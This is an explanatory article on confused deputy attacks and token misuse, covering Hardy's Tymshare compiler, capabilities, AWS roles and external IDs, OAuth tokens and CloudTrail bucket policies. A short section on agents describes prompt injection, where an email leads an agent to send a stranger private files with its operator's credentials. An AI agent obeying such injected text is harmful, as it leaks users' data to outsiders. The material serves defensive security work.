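# Confused deputies and misused tokens in cloud identity systems, and how the remedies apply to language-model agents

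## Background: deputies, permissions and tokens

In computer security, a deputy is a program that uses its own authority to act on requests from others. It becomes a confused deputy when someone gets it to use that authority for a requester who was not entitled to the result. Cloud services are deputies that act for many customers at once and often hold permissions in those customers' accounts. They also rely on tokens, which are small signed credentials that one program presents to another. A related failure occurs when a service accepts a token in a place, or for a purpose, that its issuer never intended. An attacker can exploit either failure without guessing a password or breaking any cryptography.

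### The compiler at Tymshare

The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's operating system protected files much as Unix does. A compiler was in a directory called SYSX, and users who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare's staff had also made the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to (SYSX)STAT, a file in the same directory whose name was fixed in the compiler's code. To allow this, they gave the compiler a permission called "home files license", which let a program write files in the directory that held it.

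The license also let the compiler write to Tymshare's billing records, which were kept in the same directory as the statistics, in (SYSX)BILL. One user learned that name and supplied it as the debugging file. The compiler then asked the operating system to open the file for output. The operating system allowed the request because the compiler held home files license, and debugging output replaced the billing records.

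Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects each one. The compiler could refuse any file outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse names in SYSX, but the directory did not yet have that name when the programmer wrote the code, and some people were allowed to write there. Checking only for (SYSX)BILL would leave the directory's other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The debugging code was correct until somebody granted the license. To foresee the problem, that person would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

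He traces the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the license. It was supposed to use the license's authority to write statistics and the user's to write debugging output. But a request to open a file could not specify which authority was meant, so the operating system accepted either.

Tymshare first tried adding a system call to "switch hats", which let the compiler select one of its two authorities before opening a file. When it selected the user's authority, a request to open (SYSX)BILL failed, as it should. But the fix did not generalize. Some applications needed more than two authorities, there were other kinds of permission besides access to files, and the changes spread through the system. The rules for opening a file were already complicated, with fourteen "and"s and "or"s the last time Hardy wrote them down.

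He came to prefer capabilities as the remedy. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and authorizes its holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of typing its name. The compiler would then use the matching capability to write each kind of output. A user with no right to the billing file would not have a capability for it, and so could not give one to the compiler.

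Narrowing a deputy's permission reduces the damage it can do when confused, but does not stop the confusion. If the compiler's license had covered only (SYSX)STAT, the billing records would have been safe, but a user could still have named (SYSX)STAT as the debugging file and destroyed the statistics. Hardy warns anyone who attempts a repair without capabilities to remember that file. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) simplifies the story so that the compiler has permission to write the billing file itself, for billing, and the attack works just as well.

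Hardy's account describes a single case. He took part in the events, wrote about them years later, and says he changed inessential details. He was also senior architect at Key Logic, whose operating system, KeyKOS, used capabilities throughout, so he had a stake in the answer. His report that capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems built on access lists rests on his own experience. The mechanism of the failure does not depend on the details he changed, his stake in capabilities or this comparison.

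### Access lists and capabilities

The access matrix is the usual way to picture permissions. It is a grid with a row for each party that may act and a column for each resource, and Hardy's case fits into two rows.

| | (SYSX)STAT | (SYSX)BILL | The user's own file |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | none | none | write |
| The compiler, by its license | write | write | none |

An access list stores a column of this grid with the resource, recording who may do what to it. A capability system stores a row with each program, as references to the resources it may use. Under access lists, a program refers to a resource by a name that anybody can write down, and the permission to use it is stored separately. In a capability system, the reference is the permission, so a party cannot point a deputy at a resource without also supplying the right to use it. Many textbooks conclude that the two systems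 hold the same information in a different order, which Miller and colleagues call the equivalence myth.

They also supply the term for what went wrong at Tymshare. Ambient authority is authority that a program exercises automatically, without specifying which of its permissions it means to use. They compare it to a world of doors without keys, where doors open for anyone deemed worthy. When a Unix program opens a file by name, for example, it presents no particular credential, and the request succeeds or fails based on all the permissions the program has.

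Unix also offers something close to Hardy's remedy. When a program opens a file, the system returns a file descriptor, a handle to that open file that also fixes whether the holder may read or write. Lecture slides from the University of Texas, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, describe a version of the compiler that uses descriptors. A small launcher with little authority opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler. If the user names the billing file, the launcher cannot open it, so the compiler receives no descriptor for it.

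Researchers disagree about how well capabilities prevent confused deputy attacks. Miller and colleagues concede that a program can hold distinct keys and still go wrong, for instance by trying every key it has until one fits. Rajani, Garg and Rezk raised a stronger objection in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016). Using a small programming language built for the purpose, they formally defined what it means for a program to be free of such attacks and proved that capabilities do not guarantee it. Capabilities stop many attacks in which the adversary explicitly designates the resource, but not all those in which the designation is implicit. For example, if a deputy chooses between two of its own files according to a number in the request, the requester decides which file changes without handing over a reference to either. They found restrictions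 on programs under which capabilities do suffice, but describe them as so strong that the language becomes useless for almost all practical purposes. They propose instead to track where each value came from, so that data from an adversary cannot silently determine what the deputy does with its own authority.

Hardy's remedy covers Hardy's case and many similar ones, but it is not enough for a deputy that acts on influence rather than names.

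### Principals, roles and temporary credentials

In cloud systems, accounts, services and stored data take the place of the compiler and its directory. A principal is a person, program, account or service that can be granted authority. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), a large cloud provider, principals often act through roles. AWS's *IAM roles*, part of its guide to Identity and Access Management, defines a role as an identity with specific permissions but no password or long-term key. Anyone who qualifies can take on a role temporarily, which AWS calls assuming the role.

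Two sets of rules govern a role. The permissions policy lists what the role may do and to which resources, and the trust policy determines who may assume the role and under what conditions. A mistake in the permissions policy gives too much power to a party that is meant to have the role, while a mistake in the trust policy lets the wrong party assume it.

When a principal assumes a role, AWS issues temporary credentials for that session. These last from a few minutes to several hours, according to AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM*, after which AWS refuses requests made with them. Expiry limits how long leaked credentials are useful, but it doesn't stop a confused deputy, which can obtain new ones.

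A principal that assumes a role gives up its own permissions until it leaves the role. This resembles the "switch hats" call and improves on it, because an administrator can create many roles, whereas Tymshare had two hats. But the role applies for the whole session. When the program names a resource, AWS checks whether the role's permissions cover it, so authority inside the role is still ambient. If one program serves a hundred customers through a single role, the role alone does not identify which customer a request is for.

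AWS also lets an owner attach a policy directly to some resources, such as a storage bucket. This policy is an access list, a column of the grid, while the permissions policy on a role is a row. Neither is a capability in Hardy's sense, because the request still refers to its target by an identifier that other people may know.

### OAuth and its tokens

Roles govern access to one provider's accounts. OAuth, a framework from the Internet Engineering Task Force, is for people who want an application to reach data that another company holds. The old method was to give the application their password, which let it do everything they could do until they changed it. With OAuth, the application instead gets a limited credential called an access token.

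*The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a draft intended to replace the 2012 version of the standard, describes four parties, using a bank as an example. The resource owner is the user whose transaction history the bank holds. The resource server is the bank's service that stores this history, and the client is a financial management service that requests access to it. The authorization server, which the bank also runs in this example, controls what access the client gets.

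The usual exchange runs as follows:

1. The client sends the user to the authorization server.
2. The user signs in there and approves the request, so the client never sees the password.
3. The authorization server sends the user back to the client with a temporary code.
4. The client exchanges the code for an access token.
5. The client presents the token to the resource server, which validates it and returns the data.

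The authorization server applies its policies only when it creates the token. After that, the resource server can rely on the access recorded in the token without working out the policy again for every request. This saves a good deal of coordination between servers. It also makes step 5 especially important, because no later step will make up for a check that the resource server skips.

The common kind of token is a bearer token. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, define this as a token that any party in possession of it can use in the same way as any other. The holder does not have to prove possession of a secret key. A service that accepts the token cannot tell from it how the holder got it, just as a shop cannot tell how a customer got a banknote.

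Access tokens have no single required format, but many authorization servers use the JSON Web Token, a signed list of statements called claims. Bertocci (2021), in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, gives an example. Decoded, with its serial number left out and its two addresses shortened to host names, it looks like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "authorization-server.example.com",
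  "aud": "rs.example.com",
  "sub": "5ba552d67",
  "client_id": "s6BhdRkqt3",
  "scope": "openid profile reademail",
  "iat": 1618354090,
  "exp": 1639528912
}
```

The "iss" (issuer) claim identifies the authorization server that created the token. The "sub" (subject) claim identifies the user on whose behalf the client acts, with an identifier that is meaningful only to the servers involved. When no user is involved, as when a nightly program fetches its own data, "sub" should identify the client application instead. The "client_id" claim identifies the client in either case.

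The audience, "aud", is the recipient for which the token is valid, here a resource server at rs.example.com. The scope is a space-separated list of the kinds of access the token permits. OAuth defines no scope values, so the authorization server decides what "reademail" means, and the resource server has to enforce it. Audience and scope are easy to confuse, but the audience restricts where the client may use the token, while the scope restricts what the client may do with it there.

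The last two claims are times, counted in seconds from the start of 1970. The authorization server issued this token on 13 April 2021, and it expires about 245 days later, on 15 December. That lifetime is too long to use as a model. The token in Jones and Hardt's sample response lasts 3,600 seconds, or one hour, and Hardt and colleagues describe access tokens as short-lived so that a leaked one does less harm.

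None of these claims directly identifies a tenant, which is one customer's isolated share of a service that many customers use. Such a service has to determine the tenant from the issuer, an additional claim or its own records.

### Two failures

AWS's *The confused deputy problem* defines the problem as a security issue in which an entity without permission for an action can "coerce" a more privileged entity to perform it. "Coerce" is a little strong for Tymshare, where the user only filled in a file name. Miller and colleagues emphasize the deputy, which manages authority from several sources and is manipulated into using that authority inappropriately. Both definitions share the essential point that the damage is done with the deputy's own authority. Rajani and colleagues count several familiar web attacks as confused deputy problems, including cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile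 page causes a visitor's browser to send a request to a site where the visitor is already signed in.

Token-scope confusion is the acceptance or use of a token for a recipient, tenant or permission it was not issued for. The term covers forms that the standards name separately. Jones and Hardt describe "token redirect", where an attacker presents a token issued for one resource server to another, which wrongly treats the token as meant for it. Bertocci uses "cross-JWT confusion" for mixing up tokens from the same issuer, and requires authorization servers to prevent it by giving distinct resources distinct audience values. A service can also confuse tenants, by accepting a genuine token from one customer's user and returning another customer's records, or permissions, by letting a client with a read-only token delete a file.

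| | Confused deputy | Token-scope confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Authority at work | The deputy's own | The authority that a token represents |
| State of the credential | Valid, and held by its proper owner | Valid, but outside its recipient, tenant or permissions |
| Question left unasked | For whom is the deputy doing this? | Did the issuer intend this token for this service, tenant and action? |
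| Example | The compiler overwrites the billing file | A calendar service accepts a token meant for a photo service |

The difference affects the choice of remedy. At Tymshare, the operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write the file, and it was. A better check on the compiler's credential would not have helped, because the credential was valid. The audience claim in a redirected token shows that the token was issued for a different service, so the receiving service can read the claim and refuse the token. Plain theft is a third problem, because none of these checks stops a thief who presents a stolen bearer token to the service it was issued for and stays within its scope.

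### Agents as deputies

An agent is a language model connected to tools through which it can read data and take actions. The model produces a tool call, which names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as the address and text of an email. Ordinary software then carries out the call, often with credentials that the agent's operator has provided, which makes the agent a deputy. Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that steers the agent as if it were an instruction from its user. For example, an email from a stranger might contain a sentence that leads the agent to send the stranger private files, using access the stranger lacks. A language model receives its user's instructions and the stranger's email as text in the same input, whereas the compiler at Tymshare took the name of its debugging file from one known place in the user's command.

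## Finding the confused deputies in a system

To find the confused deputies in a system, an engineer has to check who caused each call and where the name of its target came from. A list of permissions will not reveal the deputies, because every permission on it may be correct, as the compiler's license was at Tymshare.

### Tracing the calls

A trust boundary is any point where a request passes between parties that hold different permissions, such as a customer's browser and a company's server, or that server and its database. For every call that crosses one, the engineer answers four questions:

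1. Who asked? This is the party whose request set the call in motion, which is often not the program that sent it.
2. Who chose the target? The target is whatever the call reads, changes or sends data to. The engineer follows its identifier (a file path, a customer number, a web address) back to the place where it entered the system.
3. Whose credential does the call use?
4. Who checks that the requester may reach the target? A check that the deputy may reach it does not count.

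A call fails if it uses the deputy's credential on a target that someone else chose, and nobody checks that person's right to it.

Direct calls are easy to trace. *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* (Gallo, 2026) lists other routes by which a request can cause an effect, including stored values, queues, timers and callbacks. For example, if a customer saves a file path and a nightly job later opens that file, the customer chose the target, even though no customer request triggered the job.

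In an invented example, many shops use the same invoicing service. Its server has one key to a file store, and the key opens every shop's folder. A clerk at a shop called Alder requests the March invoices as a PDF and types the path of a logo to print at the top.

| Call | Who asked | Who chose the target | Credential | Who checks the requester's right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser orders the PDF from the server | Alder's clerk | The clerk | The clerk's session | The server | Passes |
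| Server reads invoices from the database | Alder's clerk | The server, from the shop recorded in the session | The server's database account | The server, at sign-in | Passes |
| Server fetches the logo from the file store | Alder's clerk | The clerk, by typing a path | The server's file-store key | Nobody | **Fails** |
| Server adds an entry to the billing log | Alder's clerk | The programmer, in the code | The server's log account | Nobody | Passes only if a rule allows it |

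The clerk can type "birch/signature.png", the path to the scanned signature of another shop's owner. The file store checks the server's key, which opens Birch's folder, and the signature appears at the top of Alder's PDF. The database account has access as broad as the key's, but the clerk can't name another shop when the server reads invoices. The server could prevent the misuse by building the logo's path from the shop in the session, or by fetching the file with a credential that belongs to the clerk.

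Alan Karp, who works on the safety of AI agents, gives a shorter rule in a mailing-list thread started by Miller (2026), *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*: "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else." This rule covers the questions about the target and the credential but leaves out the check on the requester's permissions, which Karp distrusts. He says a deputy is often not allowed to learn what those permissions are, and gives HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, as an example. In such cases, fetching the file with the requester's own credential is the better fix, because the deputy doesn't need to know the requester's permissions.

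### The formal condition

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, states the failure in terms of privileges. A privilege is a pair (*o*, *r*), an operation and the resource it applies to. A confused deputy exists when there are a user *U*, a deputy *D* and a privilege (*o*, *r*) such that:

- *U* does not hold (*o*, *r*);
- *D* does hold it;
- *U* sends *D* a request;
- as a consequence of that request, *D* carries out (*o*, *r*).

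In the invoicing service, *o* is "read" and *r* is Birch's signature file, and all four conditions hold.

Rajani and colleagues instead define the absence of an attack, by comparing outcomes. A program is safe if, for every location an attacker would like to overwrite, either the final contents are the same whatever the attacker does, or the attacker could have written those contents there directly. This avoids deciding what "as a consequence" means, and it suggests a practical experiment of running the system twice with different input from the attacker to see whether a protected record differs. But the definition covers only writing, so it excludes the leaked signature. In their small language, any command may read through any read reference it has.

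Both definitions wrongly classify a program as vulnerable when it is meant to do what its user cannot. On Unix, ordinary users cannot write to the file that stores everyone's passwords, but the password-changing program can, and it does so when a user asks. The program meets all four of Gallo's conditions. It is also unsafe by Rajani and colleagues' test, because the file's contents depend on a user who could not have written them directly. An engineer who applied either definition unchanged would report every payment gateway and password form as a vulnerability.

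Both papers therefore also consider what the system's designers intended. Gallo distinguishes authority to perform an action from authority to cause it. A shopper cannot move money inside a bank's systems but may cause a payment, so a gateway that makes the payment acts within the shopper's authority. A deputy is confused only when the request designates a target and the requester was not entitled to cause the deputy's action on that target. The deputy's own housekeeping, such as the statistics that Hardy's compiler kept, is separate because the deputy does it for itself.

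Rajani and colleagues let the programmer mark code as endorsed, meaning that it intentionally acts on another party's behalf. Their example is a compiler that charges by the size of the source file. Users legitimately influence the billing file by submitting longer or shorter programs, so the code that writes the bill is endorsed and the definition of a confused deputy attack no longer applies to it. The code that writes to a file the user named is not endorsed, so an attack there still counts.

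Even with both additions, an engineer still has to decide which actions to permit. An endorsement exempts code without testing whether it limits the user's influence, and Gallo's model takes the list of things a requester may cause as given. For the password program, the rule might be that a user who has proved their identity may replace the password in their own entry and change nothing else. For the billing log, it might be that each export adds one entry, under the clerk's own shop, with a page count that the server measured. If the clerk's request could supply the shop or the page count, the call would break this rule and fail the trace.

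In the trace, the logo fetch belongs to the clerk's request because the clerk supplied the path. A programmer might wrongly attribute the fetch to the server itself, since the server needs the logo to draw the page. Gallo concedes that a deputy under an attacker's influence could make the same error, treating an action that a request caused as one it had started itself, and leaves the problem to future work.

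### Telling the failure from its neighbours

A thief uses a stolen token directly, without tricking a deputy. Some systems prevent this by tying a token to a cryptographic key so that only its proper holder can present it. But as Gallo observes, the proper holder can still use such a token on behalf of the wrong request, as a confused deputy does.

Excess privilege can also cause harm without a deputy. If an administrator had mistakenly given Alder's clerk permission to read Birch's folder, the clerk could open the signature without the server's help. The server's own key is also broader than necessary, but that is a different fault from using the key on a path that the clerk typed. Karp says that least privilege, which means granting a program only what it needs, has nothing to do with confused deputies. This is true of the cause, but a narrower key would still have limited the damage, as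 a narrower license would have at Tymshare.

In cross-site request forgery, the browser is the confused deputy. A hostile page sets the target of a request, the browser attaches the user's cookie, and the site checks the cookie. Sites usually defend against this by putting a secret value in their own forms. The hostile page cannot read that value, so it cannot send it.

Confused deputies on the web also take other forms. Barth (2010) defined cross-site request forgery as an attack on the integrity of a user's session. In reply, Close (2010) describes a program that copies files for a customer of a storage service by downloading from one address and uploading to another. If the storage service is hostile, it can give the program a source address that the program can read but the service cannot. The program then downloads the private data and uploads it where the service can read it. This attack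 steals data rather than changing it, and it requires no hostile page in anyone's browser.

In server-side request forgery, an attacker gets a server to send a request to an address the attacker chooses. This is a confused deputy attack only if the server can reach something there that the attacker cannot, such as a machine that accepts requests only from the company's internal network. If the invoicing service had accepted a web address for the logo, the failing row of the trace would have been an example of this attack. The FTP bounce attack, which Rajani and colleagues list as a confused deputy attack, is older and similar. A client could tell a file-transfer server which machine to send data to, and an attacker would name a third machine.

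Researchers agree less about whether injection attacks involve confused deputies. In SQL injection, an attacker types text into a web form and the site's database runs part of it as a command. Rajani and colleagues say that one of their confused deputy examples could model this, because the attacker controls what the server writes with its own authority. Karp, discussing administrative scripts that fail to clean their input, says that confused deputies have nothing to do with improperly sanitized inputs. He defines the problem by who designated the resource, while Rajani and colleagues define it by who influenced the result. Their disagreement over what capabilities can achieve comes largely from this difference in definition.

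### Whether access lists can suffice

Tyler Close's *ACLs Don't* (2009), a report from HP Laboratories, argues that access control lists (ACLs) cannot produce correct decisions when an interaction involves more than two principals, because information needed for the decision is lost from one message to the next.

Close (2009) worked through an example that June on a mailing list of the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards. A photo site and a printing company both keep files at the same storage service. Normally, a user prints a picture like this:

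1. The photo site asks the printer for a new print job.
2. The printer creates a file called job123 at the storage service, gives the photo site permission to write to it, and replies with its address.
3. The photo site tells the storage service to copy photo123 to job123.

A hostile printer instead replies with the address of photo456, another of the user's pictures. The photo site then tells the storage service to copy photo123 to photo456. The request's Origin header identifies the photo site as the sender. Because the photo site is allowed to write to photo456, the storage service makes the copy, overwriting the old picture.

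A stricter check on the sender would not help, because the label is accurate and the photo site does have permission. The storage service receives no information that the printer chose photo456, since the photo site would send an identical request if the user wanted to replace that picture. For the trace's last question, this means that when one party makes the request and another chose the target, somebody must check the rights of the party that chose it.

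Ian Hickson, another participant, objected that the photo site was simply trusting potentially hostile input. Close asked what validation it should have done. The photo site could refuse any address that belongs to its own pictures, but it would need to recognize every name the storage service might accept for them. Hardy had already found such checks inadequate for the compiler. The site could check with the storage service whether the printer may write to photo456, but the service would then have to disclose one customer's permissions to another. Close proposed web-keys, which are web addresses that also carry the right to use what they name. The messages keep the same format, but the printer cannot send a web-key for photo456 unless somebody has given it one.

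An access-list system can also check more than the immediate sender. Java and Microsoft's .NET use stack inspection, which examines the chain of program calls that led to a sensitive action and requires all the code in that chain to have sufficient permission. Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann (2007), in *Beyond stack inspection*, describe the known flaw that code which has finished running, and so has left the chain, may still have influenced the action. The printer has likewise left the chain, because it has already replied by the time the photo site sends the copy request. Browsers have even less to inspect, because they distinguish only origins and so treat several widgets running in one page as a single party, as Close notes in a message that van Kesteren (2009) quotes.

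Stachowiak (2009), writing from Apple, disagreed with Close on the mailing list. He argued that the literature on capabilities was mostly about whether they had particular technical flaws and could match access lists, and that it did not settle how to design security systems.

Rajani and colleagues agree with Close that access lists alone offer no defence. They compared four mechanisms on short programs to see where capabilities also fall short.

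| What the attacker does | Access lists | Capabilities | Tracking values | Tracking values and branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the file that the deputy will write | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Supplies content that the deputy copies into a protected file | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Sets a yes-or-no value that decides what the deputy writes | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped |
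| Supplies content for a shared slot's target, when the slot already refers to a protected file | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped |

Capabilities fail in the last three programs because the deputy gets its reference from its own code or from memory set up beforehand, so the attacker does not need to supply one.

Tracking labels every value with the least trusted source that went into it. The system then refuses to write a value to a location more trusted than its label. To catch the yes-or-no attack, it must also treat everything written inside a branch as untrusted if the program took that branch because of an untrusted value. Rajani and colleagues prove that this full version stops every confused deputy attack in their language, except in code that a programmer has endorsed. It is also slower and stricter, and halts some programs for copying a value from a less trusted place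 to a more trusted one even when there is no attacker.

Both kinds of tracking use ordinary access-list checks. In this model, access lists can suffice if every value carries a record of its origin, which is the information that Close says is lost in messages. His argument holds against access lists that check only the sender. To protect the printing example with tracking, the photo site would have to mark the address as the printer's choice when it sent the copy request, and the storage service would have to check the printer's rights before writing. Web-keys protect that example more simply, but they would not stop an attacker who only supplies content.

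Gallo's *Full Provenance* states a more general rule. Authority may shrink but never grow as one event causes another, and when two chains of events meet, the result keeps only the authority that both carried. If a system follows the rule and records every relevant cause, a request can never cause an action that exceeds its authority. The proof is short because the rule excludes the failure almost by definition, but recording the causes is hard. The rule can also be too strict. In the printing example, the printer's reply carried no right to overwrite photo456, so the rule would prevent the photo site from doing so. But the reply carried no right to read photo123 either, so the rule would also block the legitimate print job unless somebody had explicitly authorized that combination. Gallo allows such exceptions, but they again require the designers to write down what they intended.

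Even the trace's second question is hard to answer for a language-model agent. An ordinary program's code shows where a file path came from, but an agent may compose the path after reading a user's instructions, several web pages and its own notes. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) concludes that authorizing an agent's action requires knowing which inputs caused it and where they originated. The paper defines functions that would supply this information, but presents them as requirements rather than working tools, because the information has to be inferred from the workings of a neural network. Until such tools exist, an engineer tracing an agent should assume that anyone whose text the agent has read may have chosen the target.

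### A negative test

The test for the invoicing service needs two shops, Alder and Birch. The tester first confirms that birch/signature.png exists and that the server's key can read it, so that a missing file isn't mistaken for a refusal. The tester then signs in as Alder's clerk and requests a PDF with that path as the logo. The server must refuse this request, and must also refuse when the tester saves the path in Alder's settings and leaves a nightly job to produce the PDF.

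## Letting a vendor or a cloud service act in an account

The invoicing server stored its shops' files itself, so it could control access to them. Many deputies instead work inside their customers' accounts. A company may hire a vendor to monitor its AWS spending, or let one AWS service write to storage that another service manages. The account's owner has to write a rule that admits the deputy only when it is acting for the right party.

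### A vendor with two customers

AWS illustrates the problem with an invented vendor, Example Corp, which reads customers' AWS accounts to help them cut costs. Each customer creates a role for the vendor and tells it the role's Amazon Resource Name (ARN). An ARN is the identifier AWS gives to a role, bucket or other resource. It contains the account number and the role's name, and other people can often learn or guess it. The attack takes four steps:

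1. The first customer creates a role called ExampleRole, with a trust policy that lets Example Corp's AWS account assume it.
2. Example Corp uses the role's ARN to get temporary credentials and read the first customer's account.
3. A second customer signs up with Example Corp and enters the same ARN, as if the role were its own.
4. Example Corp assumes ExampleRole again and gives the second customer access to the first customer's resources.

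In the last step, AWS confirms that the request comes from Example Corp, but it cannot detect that Example Corp is now working for somebody else.

An external ID supplies that information. It is a value that the vendor sends whenever it asks to assume a role, and the role's trust policy can require a particular value. Example Corp assigns 12345 to the first customer and 67890 to the second. The first customer then adds a condition to the trust policy, shown here with 999999999999 as Example Corp's account number:

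```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": {
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Principal": {"AWS": "999999999999"},
    "Action": "sts:AssumeRole",
    "Condition": {"StringEquals": {"sts:ExternalId": "12345"}}
  }
}
```

When the second customer enters the first customer's ARN, Example Corp looks up the requesting customer's ID and sends 67890. The trust policy requires 12345, so AWS refuses the request. Alibaba Cloud's documentation describes the same design for its own service.

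The defence works only if the second customer cannot make Example Corp send 12345. In *Securely Using External ID for Accessing AWS Accounts Owned by Others*, Dileepan and McDowell therefore tell vendors to generate the ID themselves. If customers chose it, the second customer could enter 12345 along with the stolen ARN. Letting customers edit the ID later creates the same weakness, although a vendor can safely offer a button that generates a new random one. Each customer's ID must also be unique, because two customers with the same ID could each reach the other's account by supplying its ARN. The vendor has to prevent duplicates, since no one else sees all the IDs.

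AWS recommends a separate random ID for each AWS account, even when one customer owns several. Praetorian's *AWS IAM Assume Role Vulnerabilities Found in Many Top Vendors* (2020) reports that some large customers have more than 50 accounts and want to use a single ID for all of them, so vendors make the ID editable. An attacker who learns the ID from a poorly protected account could then use it to reach the company's most sensitive account.

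AWS does not treat the external ID as a secret, and anyone with permission to view the role can read it. Knowing that the first customer's ID is 12345 doesn't help the second customer, who can't choose which ID Example Corp sends. It doesn't help an outsider either, because the request must also come from Example Corp's AWS account. Even so, AWS advises against IDs that someone could guess, such as the vendor's phone number.

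Praetorian, a security company, goes further and tells vendors to protect the ID like a private key, because many vendors let customers change the ID and an attacker then needs only to discover the right value. None of the vendor websites it investigated limited how many guesses a customer could make. Keeping the ID secret is a useful second defence when a vendor has made a mistake, but a vendor that controls the ID properly doesn't depend on it.

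### How often vendors got it wrong

Praetorian surveyed 90 vendors and reported on 12 June 2020 that 37% had not implemented the external ID correctly. Another 15% displayed an ID that customers could not edit, but their servers accepted a different one if the tester changed it in the browser's request.

Whenever the testers changed an ID successfully, they opened a second account with the vendor to check whether another safeguard stopped the attack. Many vendors refused to register an AWS account that another customer had already registered. This check usually stopped the attack, but it could fail after a customer left. The vendor would delete its record of the account but could not delete the role the customer had created, so an attacker could register the abandoned role. In *Cloud Vendor Integrations Gone Wrong*, Evans advises customers to delete a vendor's roles when they stop using the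 vendor.

The survey excluded vendors that offered access only by key. Most of the companies in it sold cloud security, and Praetorian found many of them while working for its clients, so the sample was not random. The survey is good evidence that the error was common in 2020, even among specialists, but it doesn't show how common the error was among vendors in general or how common it is today.

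A vendor can also detect when a customer has forgotten the condition, which leaves the role open to requests with any external ID or none. Datadog Security Labs' *A SaaS provider's guide to securely integrating with customers' AWS accounts* (2024) includes code that first tries to assume a new customer's role without an external ID and rejects the role if the attempt succeeds. Datadog suggests repeating the check on a schedule, because a customer may later remove the condition.

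An external ID doesn't protect the first customer if an attacker takes over their login at the vendor because, as Evans points out, the vendor will then send the correct ID. It also doesn't help if an attacker takes over the vendor itself and can send any ID. The trust policy above also trusts the vendor's whole AWS account, so any program there with permission to assume roles could use it. Customers can instead name a single role in the vendor's account. Datadog warns that the vendor can then never rename that role, and that deleting and recreating it would break every customer's connection.

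### A service that acts for everyone

The deputy can also be one of the cloud provider's own services. CloudTrail, for example, records activity in AWS accounts and saves the logs in S3, AWS's storage service. A company with many accounts often collects their logs in one S3 bucket. The bucket's owner permits this by naming CloudTrail's service principal, cloudtrail.amazonaws.com, in the bucket's policy. But CloudTrail uses the same service principal for every AWS customer, so the policy doesn't distinguish the owner's logging from a stranger's.

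Tamari and Luttwak, in *Breaking the Isolation*, showed a policy that CloudTrail customers had in place when the two researchers began their work in 2020. In this version the lines are in a different order and the bucket has a new name:

```json
{
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-logs/AWSLogs/123456789012/*",
  "Action": "s3:PutObject",
  "Principal": {"Service": "cloudtrail.amazonaws.com"},
  "Condition": {
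    "StringEquals": {"s3:x-amz-acl": "bucket-owner-full-control"}
  },
  "Effect": "Allow"
}
```

The condition gives the bucket's owner control of each new file but doesn't limit whose logs CloudTrail may write. The "Resource" line doesn't either, even though it allows writing only in the folder for account 123456789012, because anyone setting up CloudTrail could choose the first part of the path for the log files. An attacker could turn on CloudTrail in their own account, name the victim's bucket as the destination and choose a path inside that folder. CloudTrail would then deliver the attacker's logs there.

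A source condition closes the gap:

```json
{
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-logs/AWSLogs/123456789012/*",
  "Action": "s3:PutObject",
  "Principal": {"Service": "cloudtrail.amazonaws.com"},
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": {
      "aws:SourceAccount": "123456789012",
      "s3:x-amz-acl": "bucket-owner-full-control"
    }
  },
  "Effect": "Allow"
}
```

When CloudTrail writes a file, its request includes the number of the account it is acting for. The attacker can't change that number, just as Example Corp's second customer can't change its external ID. CloudTrail also needs permission to read the bucket's access list, and AWS's example puts the same source condition on that permission.

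Tamari and Luttwak found the same weakness in AWS Config, which records how resources are set up. A third service, the Serverless Application Repository, let attackers read private data. Customers use it to publish applications, and the policy they attached to their buckets let the service read every file. An attacker could publish an application and give the address of a private file in someone else's bucket as its "readme", and the service would fetch the file for them.

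The researchers reported the flaws on 30 November 2020, and their timeline lists them as resolved on 26 January 2021. For CloudTrail and Config, AWS stopped customers from putting "AWSLogs" in the part of the path they choose. For the repository, AWS introduced a new condition, but each customer had to add it to their existing policies. *Black Hat 2021* (2021), by Wiz, the security company where both researchers worked, describes a survey five months after the fix. Over 90% of the repository's buckets were still open to the attack, and over 25% of the environments surveyed still had the old CloudTrail policy. Wiz says it cannot tell whether its sample is representative of AWS customers.

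### Choosing a source condition

AWS provides four condition keys for this purpose. Two of them rely on AWS Organizations, a service that companies use to arrange their accounts in a tree.

| Condition key | Whom the service may act for | Suitable use | Who could still misuse the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| aws:SourceArn | One resource, such as a single CloudTrail configuration | A bucket with one known source of logs | Anyone who can change that configuration |
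| aws:SourceAccount | Any resource in one account | Several sources in the same account | Anyone in the account who can set up the service |
| aws:SourceOrgPaths | Any account in one branch of an organization | A bucket for one division of a company | Anyone in that branch who can set up the service |
| aws:SourceOrgID | Any account in an organization | A bucket for the whole company | Anyone in the organization who can set up the service |

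AWS's *Cross-service confused deputy prevention* recommends aws:SourceArn with the complete ARN as the most effective choice. An owner who doesn't know the complete ARN can use an asterisk for the missing part, as in "arn:aws:cloudtrail:\*:123456789012:trail/\*". The policy must then use the comparison "StringLike", because "StringEquals" treats the asterisk as an ordinary character. Support for the keys varies between services, so engineers have to check each service's documentation.

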